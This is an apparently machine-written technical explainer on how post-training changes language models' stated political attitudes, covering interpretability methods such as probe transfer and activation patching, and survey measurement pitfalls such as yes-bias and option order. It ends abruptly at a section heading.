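# Comparing the internals of base and chat models to find where stated attitudes change

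## Base models, chat models and three explanations for a changed answer

A base language model is a neural network trained only to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat model by training it further to behave as an assistant. The two models often express different positions on political or moral subjects. Because they have the same architecture and the chat model starts from the base model's weights, researchers can compare their internals layer by layer to look for where the difference arises.

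Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the unfinished sentence "Abortion access in America should be" to the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters. The base model continued with "a right, not a privilege", followed by a complaint that most US counties have no abortion provider. The chat model's response described the subject as complex and sensitive and began to list arguments for and against. The base model does not reliably produce progressive text, since it continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The two versions gave much the same advice on the best way to cook a steak.

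A stated attitude is a position that a model's answers express under a given prompt, whether or not the model holds it. This distinction matters most for a base model, because it is continuing a document that somebody might have written, which could be an advocacy page in one case and an angry op-ed in another.

Three things could explain why the answer changed from "a right" to "a complex and sensitive topic". Post-training, the further training that produces the assistant, may have changed how the model represents the politics of abortion (rewriting). It may have left that representation alone but kept it from affecting the answer (gating). Or the chat model may interpret the same words from the start as a user's request rather than the opening of a pamphlet (reinterpretation). Telling these explanations apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

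### From base model to chat model

In pretraining, the network learns from a huge body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Post-training then usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference optimization, it learns from pairs of candidate answers to favor the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this without a separate scoring model. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and training makes more likely the ones that score well with a reward model or pass a check, such as matching a known solution.

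Training recipes differ between models. Llama 3.1, as Tam describes it, went through several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling (generating several answers and keeping the best for training) and DPO, with no reinforcement learning. Comparing a base model with its chat version therefore measures the combined effect of several procedures and cannot show which of them caused a change. Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved after each stage. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used checkpoints to track how judgments of whether a person or an AI had written a text changed from stage to stage. Most of the change was already present after SFT.

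### How a prompt becomes an answer

The model splits a prompt into tokens and keeps a vector for each token position. This vector is the residual stream: every layer reads it and adds something to it. According to *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), which examined the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model has 32 layers and each vector holds 4,096 numbers. Leaving out some normalization, layer $\ell$ updates the vector at position $t$ like this:

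$$h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + A^{\ell}(h_1^{\ell-1}, \dots, h_t^{\ell-1}) + M_t^{\ell}$$

$A$ is attention, which brings in information from other positions. $M$ is a feed-forward block, which works on one position at a time. Information builds up along the way. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, simple classifiers had to tell from the vectors whether a Republican or a Democrat in Congress had written a tweet, and through layers 5 to 13 their AUC went from 0.67 to 0.89. (AUC is the chance that a random Republican tweet gets a more Republican score than a random Democratic one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

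The indices in the formula stop at $t$ because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The answer comes from the last position after the last layer. Suppose a prompt presents a text, then asks a question about it, then ends with a cue such as "Answer:". The vectors at the text positions cannot depend on the question, because the question comes later. Information computed at those positions can reach the answer only through later positions that attend to them. The question positions may copy the information and pass it on, or the last position may read it directly from the text positions, which it can do at every layer. If the question comes first, the model can use it while processing the text.

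Chat models wrap the conversation in a template of special tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends, and some of these tokens sit between the user's text and the answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, added a new end-of-turn token because the existing end-of-text token might already carry a meaning from pretraining. A base model has had little or no chance to learn what such tokens are for, so post-training can largely determine how the model uses them. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, found that template tokens were important in what chat training changed in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

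### Rewriting, gating and reinterpretation

Write $x$ for the material under judgment and $c$ for the rest of the prompt: question, instructions, template. Schematically,

$$h = E(x), \qquad a = R(h, c)$$

The encoder $E$ is the computation that builds the states at the text positions. The readout $R$ is everything that turns those states into the answer $a$. Laubrock makes the same distinction, based on a psychological model of human judgment.

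Rewriting is a change in $E$, so the same sentence now yields a different $h$. Gating is a change in $R$, which now blocks or weakens information that $h$ still contains. A gate can depend on the subject and on $c$. For example, it can let information through when the subject is steak and block it when the subject is abortion. Tam argues for a gating explanation, in which the partisan direction survives post-training but no longer affects the generated text.

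To describe reinterpretation, let $\rho(x, c)$ be the early layers' interpretation of $x$ given the preceding context $c$, so that $h = E(\rho(x, c))$. The chat model may have the same $E$ as the base model but apply it to a different input. Reinterpretation could be classed as rewriting, since the states at the text positions change in both cases, but different changes would undo them. If reinterpretation fully explains the changed answer, presenting the abortion sentence to the base model as a user's question should produce something close to the chat model's answer, without changing any weights.

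Gating is only one way to change a readout. The following example uses invented numbers to show the others. Suppose a model judges three statements, and $h$ has two components: how far the statement favors wider access to abortion ($h_1$), and how contested its subject is ($h_2$). The base model's answer score is $h_1$, and a positive score means agreement.

| Statement | $h = (h_1, h_2)$ | Base: $h_1$ | Gate: $0.1 \times h_1$ | Offset: $h_1 - 3$ | New weights: $-h_2$ |
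|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.2 | −1 | −1 |
| B | (1, 3) | 1 | 0.1 | −2 | −3 |
| C | (−2, 2) | −2 | −0.2 | −5 | −2 |

The gate keeps the order of the statements and the sign of every answer. But it shrinks the gap between A and C from 4 to 0.4, so any competing influence, such as a learned push toward "there are various perspectives", will outweigh it. The offset keeps every gap the same but turns every answer into disagreement. The new weights reorder the statements, putting B below C.

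In signal detection theory, sensitivity ($d'$) is how well the answers separate two classes of items, in units of the spread within a class, and the criterion is how far the answers lean one way regardless of the item. If random variation with a standard deviation of 1 enters after the readout, $d'$ between statements like B and statements like C is 3 in the base model, 0.3 with the gate, 3 with the offset and −1 with the new weights. An offset changes only the criterion. As Laubrock points out, a response bias cannot make sensitivity negative, so a negative $d'$ is a sign that the evidence reaching the answer has the items in the wrong order.

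Suppose instead that post-training had left the readout unchanged and shrunk $h_1$ inside the representation to 0.2, 0.1 and −0.2. The answers would be identical to those in the gate column, so a questionnaire of any length cannot distinguish the two cases.

### What each explanation predicts

Three kinds of internal evidence can help explain a changed answer. A linear probe is a linear classifier that predicts a label from a model's activations. In probe transfer, researchers apply one model's probe, unchanged, to the other model. A feature is one learned direction in a large sparse dictionary of activations, and it has a value for each input. In activation patching, researchers overwrite a model's internal states at chosen layers and positions with states from another run or another model.

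| Explanation | Base model's probe on the chat model | Feature activations on the same text | Exchange of internal states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Loses accuracy at the text positions, where a newly trained probe may do better | Attitude-relevant features weaken, vanish or give way to new ones | Base states at the text positions bring the base answer back |
| Gating | Works at the text positions, may lose accuracy at the answer position | The same features are active at the text positions but move the output less | States at the text positions change little; states at later positions, past the gate, carry the difference |
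| Reinterpretation | May still work, but scores shift because other information is active | Different features are active from the early layers on, many of them available in both models | States at the positions before the text, or the early layers as a whole, carry the difference |

In this table, offsets and new weights belong in the same row as gating. Researchers can, in principle, distinguish the three by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations and watching the output. In the invented example, adding one unit to $h_1$ moves the answer by 1 in the base model, 0.1 with the gate, 1 with the offset and 0 with the new weights.

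The rows overlap more than the table suggests. Rewriting and reinterpretation both alter the states at the text positions, and only changing the prompt can distinguish them. A difference caused by rewriting should persist under every wording, while one caused by reinterpretation should depend on the wording. At the answer position, gating and rewriting look alike, because a signal weakened by a gate is also a weaker representation from that point on. The same ambiguity affects any measurement of spread. Tam projected the layer-18 states of 84 prompts onto one partisan direction and found a range of 1.753 in the base model and about 0.4 in the chat model. Either a gate below layer 18 or an encoder that registers less partisan difference would produce the narrower range. Tam also acknowledges that the direction comes from a probe of the chat model, so the base model's scores on it do not by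 themselves have a partisan meaning.

Null results also need careful interpretation. A probe that transfers perfectly shows that the information is still there in the same form, but not whether the model used it to answer. If swapping the text states in the middle layers has no effect, the text may still matter because, as Laubrock notes, later positions have already attended to the model's own text states in the layers below.

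The same explanation also need not apply to every changed answer. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for two directions in the same pairs of models. The direction that separates true from false statements was nearly the same before and after post-training, but the direction that governs refusal of harmful requests was different. These results don't indicate whether a political attitude would stay the same or change. The explanations can also work in sequence for a single answer. A chat model might first register that a user is asking about politics, which is reinterpretation, and that signal might then close the gate.

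### Later in the layers, later in the prompt

Saying that a readout change happens "downstream" of the representation can mean two things. Each internal state has a layer and a token position, so a state can be downstream because it is in a later layer or because it is at a later position in the prompt, and it can be one without the other.

A finding about late layers does not by itself show that the readout changed, because the readout can change in early layers and the text states can be rewritten in late ones. If a question token in layer 6 begins to fetch something different from a text state that post-training has not altered, the readout has changed early in the network. Laubrock found a case that fits, in which early-layer weights carried a change in how the answer drew on the text. Post-training could also rewrite the states at the text positions in layer 30 of 32, with hardly any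 layers left in which the new states could affect the answer.

Dumas and colleagues replaced the layers of the Gemma 2 2B base model step by step with those of the chat model. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid began to follow instructions. When asked who had trained it, the hybrid answered OpenAI at the early stages and Google only after layers 20 to 25 had been replaced. The experiment is informative about which layers different parts of the assistant's behavior need, but not about positions in the prompt, because a replaced layer acts on the whole prompt at once.

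### The superficial alignment hypothesis and what became of it

The expectation that post-training leaves $E$ mostly unchanged predates the studies of attitudes. Zhou and colleagues called it the superficial alignment hypothesis. They proposed that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that in alignment the model learns which formats to use with users. To test this, they fine-tuned a base model with 65 billion parameters on only 1,000 selected prompts and responses, without preference optimization or reinforcement learning. Human judges found its responses equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning, in 65%.

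That is good evidence that a small amount of data can have a large effect, but weak evidence about attitudes, because the judges rated quality and nobody examined the model's internals. "Format" is also ambiguous here, since a numbered list of arguments for and against abortion access could count as a format or as a change of stated attitude from support to neutrality.

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) proposed a mechanism for the idea in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They argued that if pretraining has produced a capability $f$, fine-tuning tends to learn a small transformation $g$ on top of it, a "wrapper", so that the model computes $g \circ f$. In their main experiment, small transformers first learned to count certain letters in a string and then had to count only the letter b. The fine-tuning strings usually or always had exactly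 one more b than a. Models with little earlier practice on b used this as a shortcut, in effect counting a's and adding one. Removing 5 to 15 neurons from such a model restored the original counting, and a probe could still find the old count inside the model.

The same group trained small story-writing models and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. When they reversed the training, 44 to 88% of the stories had twists again after 30 steps, depending on the method. A control model that had never seen twists in pretraining reached 31%. There were exceptions at the higher of two learning rates, a tenth of the pretraining rate. Probes found less of the old capability when it was only loosely relevant to the new task, and attention patterns could change as well. These exceptions matter for large models with long post-training.

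In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied a real language model, Llama-7B, on a task that requires tracking which of seven boxes holds which object. They isolated 72 attention heads that alone matched the base model's 66% accuracy. They then ran the same 72 heads, unadjusted, in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, the 72 heads alone |
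|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | user conversations | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 0.82 | 0.72 |

The old circuit accounts for most of the performance in all three fine-tuned models. When Prakash and colleagues patched its components from the fine-tuned models into the base model, the base model got better at the task, so the internal states were still similar enough to exchange. The old circuit matched the full model almost perfectly only in Vicuna, the one chat model of the three, whose accuracy had barely changed. The two arithmetic models are the relevant ones for a question about changed answers, because fine-tuning did change their performance. In both, the old heads fell short of the full model, and a fresh search found circuits of 175 heads, roughly the old circuit plus additions.

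Later work has mostly narrowed the hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that the early studies had shown alignment by superficial means to be possible up to a point, without measuring how much of alignment is superficial. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, complain that "knowledge" and "capabilities" never had definitions, and propose a measure instead: the length of the shortest program that reaches performance $\delta$ on a task $T$, given the model's weights $\theta$,

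$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The hypothesis then becomes that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. For some of the tasks tested (mathematics, translation, instruction following), 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance from a model with only pretraining typically took megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training reduced that by orders of magnitude. This makes the debate more precise, but it does not help locate a changed attitude, because a gate, an offset and a line of instructions that changes how the model reads the question are all very short programs.

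Chat models reuse their base models' internal representations and add new ones. Du and colleagues mapped where the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B store facts, and the two maps had correlations above 0.98 on every dataset. Patching the base model's states into the chat model almost always worked, but patching the chat model's states into the base model often failed, which suggests that post-training had also developed representations that the base model cannot use. Dumas and colleagues found features specific to the chat model, including ones for refusals, false claims by the user and personal questions to the model.

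Laubrock finds the results on text representations largely consistent with the hypothesis, but says it does not follow that the change is confined to the last steps of processing or has only small effects. The clearest case is negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, a probe at the answer position separated true statements from false ones without error, but the model's own answers ranked them backward ($d' = -0.88$). After SFT, the $d'$ of the answers rose to 4.54, the highest value the test could register. Most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement, but the representation of the statement itself also contributed in all four models in which Laubrock traced the improvement, strongly in one.

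## Measuring the stated attitude in both models on equal terms

Before comparing the internals of a base model and its chat version, researchers need to know that the two models state different attitudes, by how much, and under which prompt. Post-training adjusts weights throughout the network, so almost any internal measurement will differ somewhat between the two models. Only a difference in their answers gives researchers a reason to investigate one internal difference rather than another.

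The size of the difference matters because patching experiments report their results as a share of it:

$$\text{share transferred} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{base}}}{s_{\text{chat}} - s_{\text{base}}}$$

If the base model scores 0.10 and the chat model 0.14, a disturbance of 0.04 from the patching itself would look like a transfer of the entire difference. Laubrock tried to locate changes in judgments of truth and of hotel reviews only in models where post-training had substantially changed the answers. Answers about statements on diverse facts had changed too little in every model, so those statements served as a control.

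### The same prompt for both models

Both models first get the same plain text, such as a statement about abortion followed by "Do you agree or disagree? Answer with one word (Agree or Disagree)" and the cue "Answer:". A base model can continue this text, and a chat model can respond to it.

The chat template is a separate condition, used only with the chat model. Comparing a base model on the plain prompt with a chat model in its template changes both the weights and the prompt, so Laubrock treats only the comparison with both models on the plain prompt as clean. The template can make a large difference. On one set of texts in the authorship study, $d'$ was 1.64 in the base version of Gemma 3 12B, 0.68 in the chat version on the same prompt, and 0.27 in the chat version with its template.

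Running both conditions also helps distinguish the explanations. A change that appears only inside the template is evidence for reinterpretation, or for a gate that responds to the template tokens, and against rewriting.

Researchers can then read the answer from the next-token probabilities instead of letting the model write. The score is the log-odds of the two answers,

$$y = \ln P(\text{Agree}) - \ln P(\text{Disagree}),$$

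where each probability is a sum over spellings, such as those with and without a leading space. The unit is the nat. At $y = 0$ the two answers are equally likely, and at $y = 2$ agreement has 88% of the probability that the two share. The score picks up shifts that are too small to change the word the model would write.

Log-odds don't show how much probability falls outside the two answers, however. If a chat model gives "Agree" 3%, "Disagree" 1% and the opening of a refusal the other 96%, the log-odds are 1.1, the same as for a model that agrees 75% of the time and never refuses. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) prevents refusals altogether by blocking every token that does not lead to one of four permitted stances and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. This makes models easier to compare but, in the paper's words, "bounds the measurement".

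A minimum answer probability guards against this. Laubrock excluded conditions from the statistical comparisons if a model put less than 30% of its probability on the two answer words. For attitudes, the answer probability is also a result, because a chat model that stops taking sides has changed its stated attitude. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed models posts by politicians from 23 countries and let them answer support, oppose, neutral or not sure. With only two options, a model that had become neutral could still seem to take a side.

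### Option order and yes-bias

In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US census survey and varied the order of the answers. For a question with $k$ options, they measured "A-bias", the probability of choosing whichever option was labeled A, minus $1/k$. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was about as strong in chat models as in base models. When the results were averaged over all orders, the base models' answers were spread almost evenly over the options, while the chat models' answers varied more from question to question. These questions were about matters such as sex and health insurance, but studies of opinions use the same prompt format.

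Averaging over both option orders cancels a preference for the first option, but it can't show a model's attitude if the model has none. A model that always picks the first option scores near zero, as would a model with centrist views. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that three base models chose the first option on at least 94.9% of the questions in every set, so they did not score the base models. Studies should therefore report the size of the order effect along with the average.

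Yes-bias, or acquiescence, is a separate problem. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) follows survey research in defining it as "the tendency to endorse any assertion made in a question, regardless of its content". The paper advises against testing for it by adding "don't you agree", because a "yes" to a negative question is ambiguous. A better test pairs each statement with its opposite. It is safer to write the opposite of "Abortion should be legal in most cases" as "Abortion should be illegal in most cases" than to add "not", because several base models in Laubrock's study misjudged negated statements.

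With two wordings and two option orders, each item needs four prompts. If the influences simply add up, the score is

$$y_{w,o} = b + w\,a + o\,r$$

Here $w$ is +1 for the statement and −1 for its reversal, and $o$ is +1 when "Agree" comes first and −1 when it comes second. The lean is $a$, the yes-bias is $b$ and the order effect is $r$. Averaging over the two orders removes $r$. Half the difference between the resulting averages for the two wordings then gives the lean, and their mean gives the yes-bias. Because there are four scores and only three unknowns, one check remains. The average of $w \cdot o \cdot y_{w,o}$ should be close to zero. If it isn't, order and wording interact, and the lean is less trustworthy.

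The following example uses invented log-odds of agreement, already averaged over both orders.

| Model | Statement | Reversal | Lean | Yes-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +0.2 | +0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Chat | +2.0 | −1.6 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Base, every score multiplied by 10 | +2.0 | +1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The base model agrees slightly with both statements, which is mostly yes-bias. The chat model agrees with the first statement (88%) and rejects the reversed statement (17% agreement). Its lean is 36 times the base model's, while its yes-bias is almost the same. The model in the last row matches the chat model exactly on the first statement, and only its response to the reversed statement shows that its agreement is mostly yes-bias.

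Reversal assumes that the two statements are opposites. Someone who wants to leave the matter to the states could reject both, and the formula would count that as a negative yes-bias. Wording can also change what an item measures, so items that mention race openly and items that only imply it need separate scores.

### When every answer becomes more extreme

The last row of the table also shows a second problem. Multiplying every log-odds by ten raises the lean from 0.05 to 0.5, although the ratios between the log-odds stay the same. A chat model that is more confident about everything will therefore seem to have stronger attitudes.

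In Laubrock's authorship tests, the log-odds of texts from the same class had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.53 nats in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 after post-training. Because of this difference in spread, comparing shifts in nats can exaggerate the gap between models. When the prompt said that 80% of the texts came from an AI rather than 20%, the base models' answers shifted by 0.18 to 1.40 nats, and those of five of the six post-trained models by 3.67 to 10.93. Measured in each model's own standard deviations, the shifts were much closer, at 0.9 to 3.3 before post-training and 2.0 to 5.3 after.

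The same correction works for a lean. If the base model in the example has a spread of 0.3 nats and the chat model has a spread of 2.0, the leans become 0.17 and 0.9 standard deviations. The chat model's lean is then about five times the base model's, instead of 36 times. The spread should come from comparable items outside the attitude under study, because a real increase in partisanship also spreads out the answers to partisan items.

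### Sensitivity and criterion without a correct answer

The sensitivity $d'$ has this correction built in. Laubrock computes it from the AUC:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\mathrm{AUC})$$

The function $z$, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations. The formula includes $\sqrt{2}$ because the AUC compares two items at a time, and the difference between two independent scores has $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard deviation of a single score. An AUC of 0.5 gives a $d'$ of 0, 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.24 gives about −1. Multiplying every log-odds by ten does not change $d'$, since the order of the items stays the same.

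The usual formula for the criterion is

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

where $H$ is the share of items in the target class that get a "yes" and $F$ the share of "yes" answers in the other class. A negative $c$ means a general tendency to say yes. In practice the two measures separate well but not perfectly. Raising the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, which should affect only the criterion, changed $c$ by 1.19 on average in Laubrock's tests and $d'$ by 0.14.

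Unlike the question of who wrote a text, the question of whether to agree with a statement about abortion has no correct answer, but the formulas still apply if something other than the model sorts the statements into two classes. Survey data can separate statements that most Democrats endorse and most Republicans reject from those with the opposite pattern. If the Democratic statements are the target class and agreement counts as "yes", $d'$ measures how reliably the model's agreement follows party lines, and $c$ measures yes-bias. A negative $d'$ then means a Republican lean, whereas in the authorship task it means that the evidence ranks the two classes in the wrong order. The question of which party a tweet came from does have a correct answer, but a model's responses to it show what the model recognizes, not what it would endorse.

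Some items have no accepted division into two classes. For a single pair of opposite statements, researchers can use the lean and yes-bias from the worked example instead of $d'$ and $c$. For a whole questionnaire, they can place the model on a scale built from human respondents' answers, or count how often its answers match those of each of two groups.

### Base and chat models on a scale of American voters

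Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, took the first approach. Their scale uses 46 questions on abortion, gun control, immigration and other policies from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. A principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of answers that varies most between respondents. In the 2022 survey, this sum captured 32% of the variation. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 on it, and strong Republicans about +4.2.

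The base and chat versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B each answered the 2022 and 2024 questions five times with "Support" listed first and five times with "Oppose" listed first. The score used each version's most frequent answer to each question.

The base models were mostly near the center, within about a point of respondents who identified with neither party. The exception was Llama, which scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions. The chat models clustered around −2.75 on those questions, close to the strong Democrats' average of −3.06. On the 2024 questions they scored between −1.84 and −2.66, and strong Democrats averaged −2.53. Every family moved left from base to chat: Qwen by 3.4 points in 2022 and 3.0 in 2024, Falcon by 2.9 and 2.4, and Llama by 1.0 and 1.6.

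The comparison excludes a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose the first option, whether that was "Support" or "Oppose". Averaging its answers over the two orders would have made it look neutral on every policy. In the other three base models, more than 85% of the answers stayed the same when the order changed.

More extreme log-odds can't explain the shift on their own, because scaling them up doesn't change which answer is more likely. Yes-bias is harder to dismiss. A base model that supported everything under both orders would pass the order check and, on a balanced set of questions, land near the center. The base models did give a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. The chat models were about as consistent as strong partisans, whose answers have a variance of roughly 0.6 when coded +1 and −1. That corresponds to about 82% of answers on one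 side. Giving the same answer to every question can't produce both an even split and an 82% split on the same questions, so yes-bias could account for the base models' position or the chat models', but not for the whole change.

Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or substantially amplifies the partisan pattern. This conclusion is reasonable for forced-choice questions in these three families, although Llama already leaned left in 2022. It doesn't contradict Tam's example of a chat model that turned neutral on abortion, because that model was writing freely. An internal comparison has to use the same kind of prompt as the behavioral difference it is meant to explain.

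The survey scores, like any questionnaire results, are not enough to tell rewriting from a changed readout. Reinterpretation is also possible, because the prompt asks the model to pretend to be a US voter. A base model might continue this as a questionnaire anybody could have filled in, while a chat model might take it as an instruction to portray a particular kind of voter. In 33 deployed models that usually took a position, removing the instruction to pretend changed the answers about as little as rewording it did. This makes the role-play a less likely cause, but the check did not include the base models.

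### Training on known mixtures of opinion

Commercial post-training data are mostly secret, so researchers comparing released models cannot trace a shift to the opinions in the data. Liu and colleagues created their own post-training data. They started with three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B) and took survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with a high school education or less, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

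For each pair, they trained on half of the questions, each in 25 rewordings. They varied the share of training answers that came from the first group's majority from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10%. They held out the other half of the questions to test whether a lean spreads to topics the training data do not cover.

All five training paths began with SFT, which also taught the models to respond with an option number. Some continued with DPO, with GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same prompt), or with both. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ as the numbers of answers that match each group's majority, the agreement score is

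$$\mathrm{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Amplification is how much further this score is from 0.5 than the first group's share of the training answers, on the same side of 0.5. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model matches Democrats 85% of the time, amplification is 15 points. The table averages the published scores over the three models, the three pairs of groups, and the eight mixtures that were neither balanced nor one-sided. The highest possible average is 25 points. Answer confidence is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one.

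| Training path | Amplification, covered questions | Amplification, uncovered questions | Answer confidence after balanced data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | −5.0 | below 0.25 |
| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | −6.6 | about 0.7 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | −7.7 | about 0.5 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | −10.3 | over 0.9 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −8.8 | nearly 0.8 |

On covered questions, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their data in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, group pair and path. On uncovered questions, the lean followed the data for mixtures between 30% and 70% and then leveled off. Some of the lean therefore carried over to these questions, but the values are negative because it was weaker than the imbalance in the data.

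Comparing raw log-odds on a few questions could make a difference in confidence look like a difference in attitude. After balanced training, all five paths produced models that sided with the two groups about equally often, but their confidence ranged from below 0.25 to over 0.9 (last column). The choice of measure also affects how the paths rank. When Liu and colleagues scored the full distribution of answers rather than only the most likely one, amplification fell for every path, and most of all for SFT alone.

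These experiments show that opinions in the training data can change a model's stated attitude, but not that this happened in released chat models, whose developers did not set out to train them on one group's survey answers. The base models were also never scored, so the experiments have no baseline.

These measurements also don't show where in the model the change is. If a partisan lean spreads to questions that training didn't cover, that suggests the model learned more than a list of answers. But the lean could spread either because training changed the model's representation of partisanship or because the same representation now has more influence on the answer.

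Models that state the same attitude can differ internally, so it is risky to infer internals from answers. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama that all sided with Democrats after two stages of training. When told to ignore the question and choose the Republican answer, versions that had been neutral after the first stage switched on 39% of the questions on which they had sided with Democrats. The rate was 14% for versions that had leaned Democratic from the start and 2% for versions that had first leaned Republican. When the researchers instead shrank the weight changes from the last stage, the versions that had first leaned Republican switched on 59% of these questions, compared with 1% for those that had always leaned Democratic. This result is not very surprising, because shrinking those changes moves the weights back toward the Republican-leaning version. It also does not identify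 the layers or positions that produced the lean.

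## Moving a probe from the base model to the chat model

Probe transfer tests whether a chat model still represents left and right the way its base model did. A survey can show that post-training moved the model's answers to the left, but not whether this representation changed. Researchers train a classifier to tell, say, Democratic from Republican statements using the base model's activations, then run the same classifier on the chat model's activations. If the classifier still works, the chat model still holds the information in much the same form. A failure means that something at that place in the network has changed, though the change may not affect the model's answers.

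The transfer experiments with the clearest results concern harmful requests, true statements, refusals, and estimates about countries and occupations. None of these is a political or moral attitude, although the estimates come close, so the experiments are useful here as tests of the method.

### How a transfer works

The classifier is often a logistic regression, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. To build a probe, researchers collect texts with known labels, run them through the base model, and record the residual stream at one layer and one token position. For an activation vector $x$, the probe's score is

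$$s(x) = w \cdot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

The vectors $\mu$ and $\sigma$ contain the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the training texts. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so that scores are positive for one label and negative for the other.

The researchers then take texts that were not used to train the probe, run them through the chat model, and score them with $w$, $b$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ unchanged. They compare the result with the probe's performance on the base model. They also train a new probe on the chat model, at the same layer and position, to measure how much information is available there. Then they repeat the procedure in reverse, training on the chat model and testing on the base model.

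Researchers should choose the probe's layer using only the base model. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers chose the layer for each of ten probes that worked best on held-out data from the starting model, and kept that layer when they applied the probe to a fine-tuned version. Picking the layer that works best on the fine-tuned model would make the transfer look better than it is. But the chat model might carry the same information a few layers later, where a probe at a fixed layer could miss it, so it helps to report the results for every layer as well.

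The token position matters for the same reason. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that researchers must choose one input vector per text before training a probe, such as the one at a designated token. A probe can transfer at the text positions but fail at the answer position. As in the behavioral comparison, both models should get the same plain text.

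Standardization, which means subtracting $\mu$ and dividing by $\sigma$, is necessary because a few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values and would otherwise dominate. It can greatly change comparisons between models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) measured the cosine between the same direction in two related models. In one pair, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts sampled. After both models' activations were divided by the base model's standard deviations, the cosine was 0.82 and hardly varied.

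When researchers transfer a probe, they can keep the base model's $\mu$ and $\sigma$ or recompute them from the chat model's activations. Keeping them is the stricter test. Suppose Democratic statements score +1 in the base model and Republican ones −1, and post-training adds the same vector to every activation, so that the scores become +3 and +1. The probe now classifies every statement as Democratic and is right half the time. The AUC is unchanged, because Democratic statements still score higher than Republican ones. Recomputing $\mu$ would bring the scores back to +1 and −1 without any new labels. If a transfer fails with the old values and works with the new ones, the activations have shifted or changed scale, but the classes are still distinguishable.

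### Labels for the text and labels for the answer

A label can describe a text or a model's answer to it. For "Abortion should be legal in most cases", a stance label records that the statement leans Democratic, and an answer label records whether a particular model agrees. Post-training may well change the answer label, but it cannot change the stance label, which doesn't depend on the model.

Confusing a probe's ability to recognize a statement's party with its ability to predict the model's answer can produce a false discovery. Suppose the base model agrees with 55 of 100 Democratic statements and 45 of 100 Republican ones, while the chat model agrees with 90 and 10. If a stance probe identifies the party of every statement correctly in both models, and we treat "Democratic" as a prediction that the model will agree, the probe will match 55% of the base model's answers and 90% of the chat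 model's. Someone who checked only these matches might conclude that post-training had created a partisan representation. In this example, the representation is the same in both models, but the chat model's answers depend on it much more.

If a probe trained on the base model's answers fails to predict the chat model's answers, the chat model may have lost the information behind the old answers, or it may still have that information but answer differently. Researchers can tell which by also testing whether the probe, when run on the chat model's activations, predicts the base model's original answers.

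The position in the prompt where a probe is trained affects what it learns from its labels. Near the end of a prompt, the activations also contain information about the answer the model is about to give. If stance and answer are correlated in the training data, a probe trained there on stance labels may detect the answer instead of the stance.

### What a rotation costs

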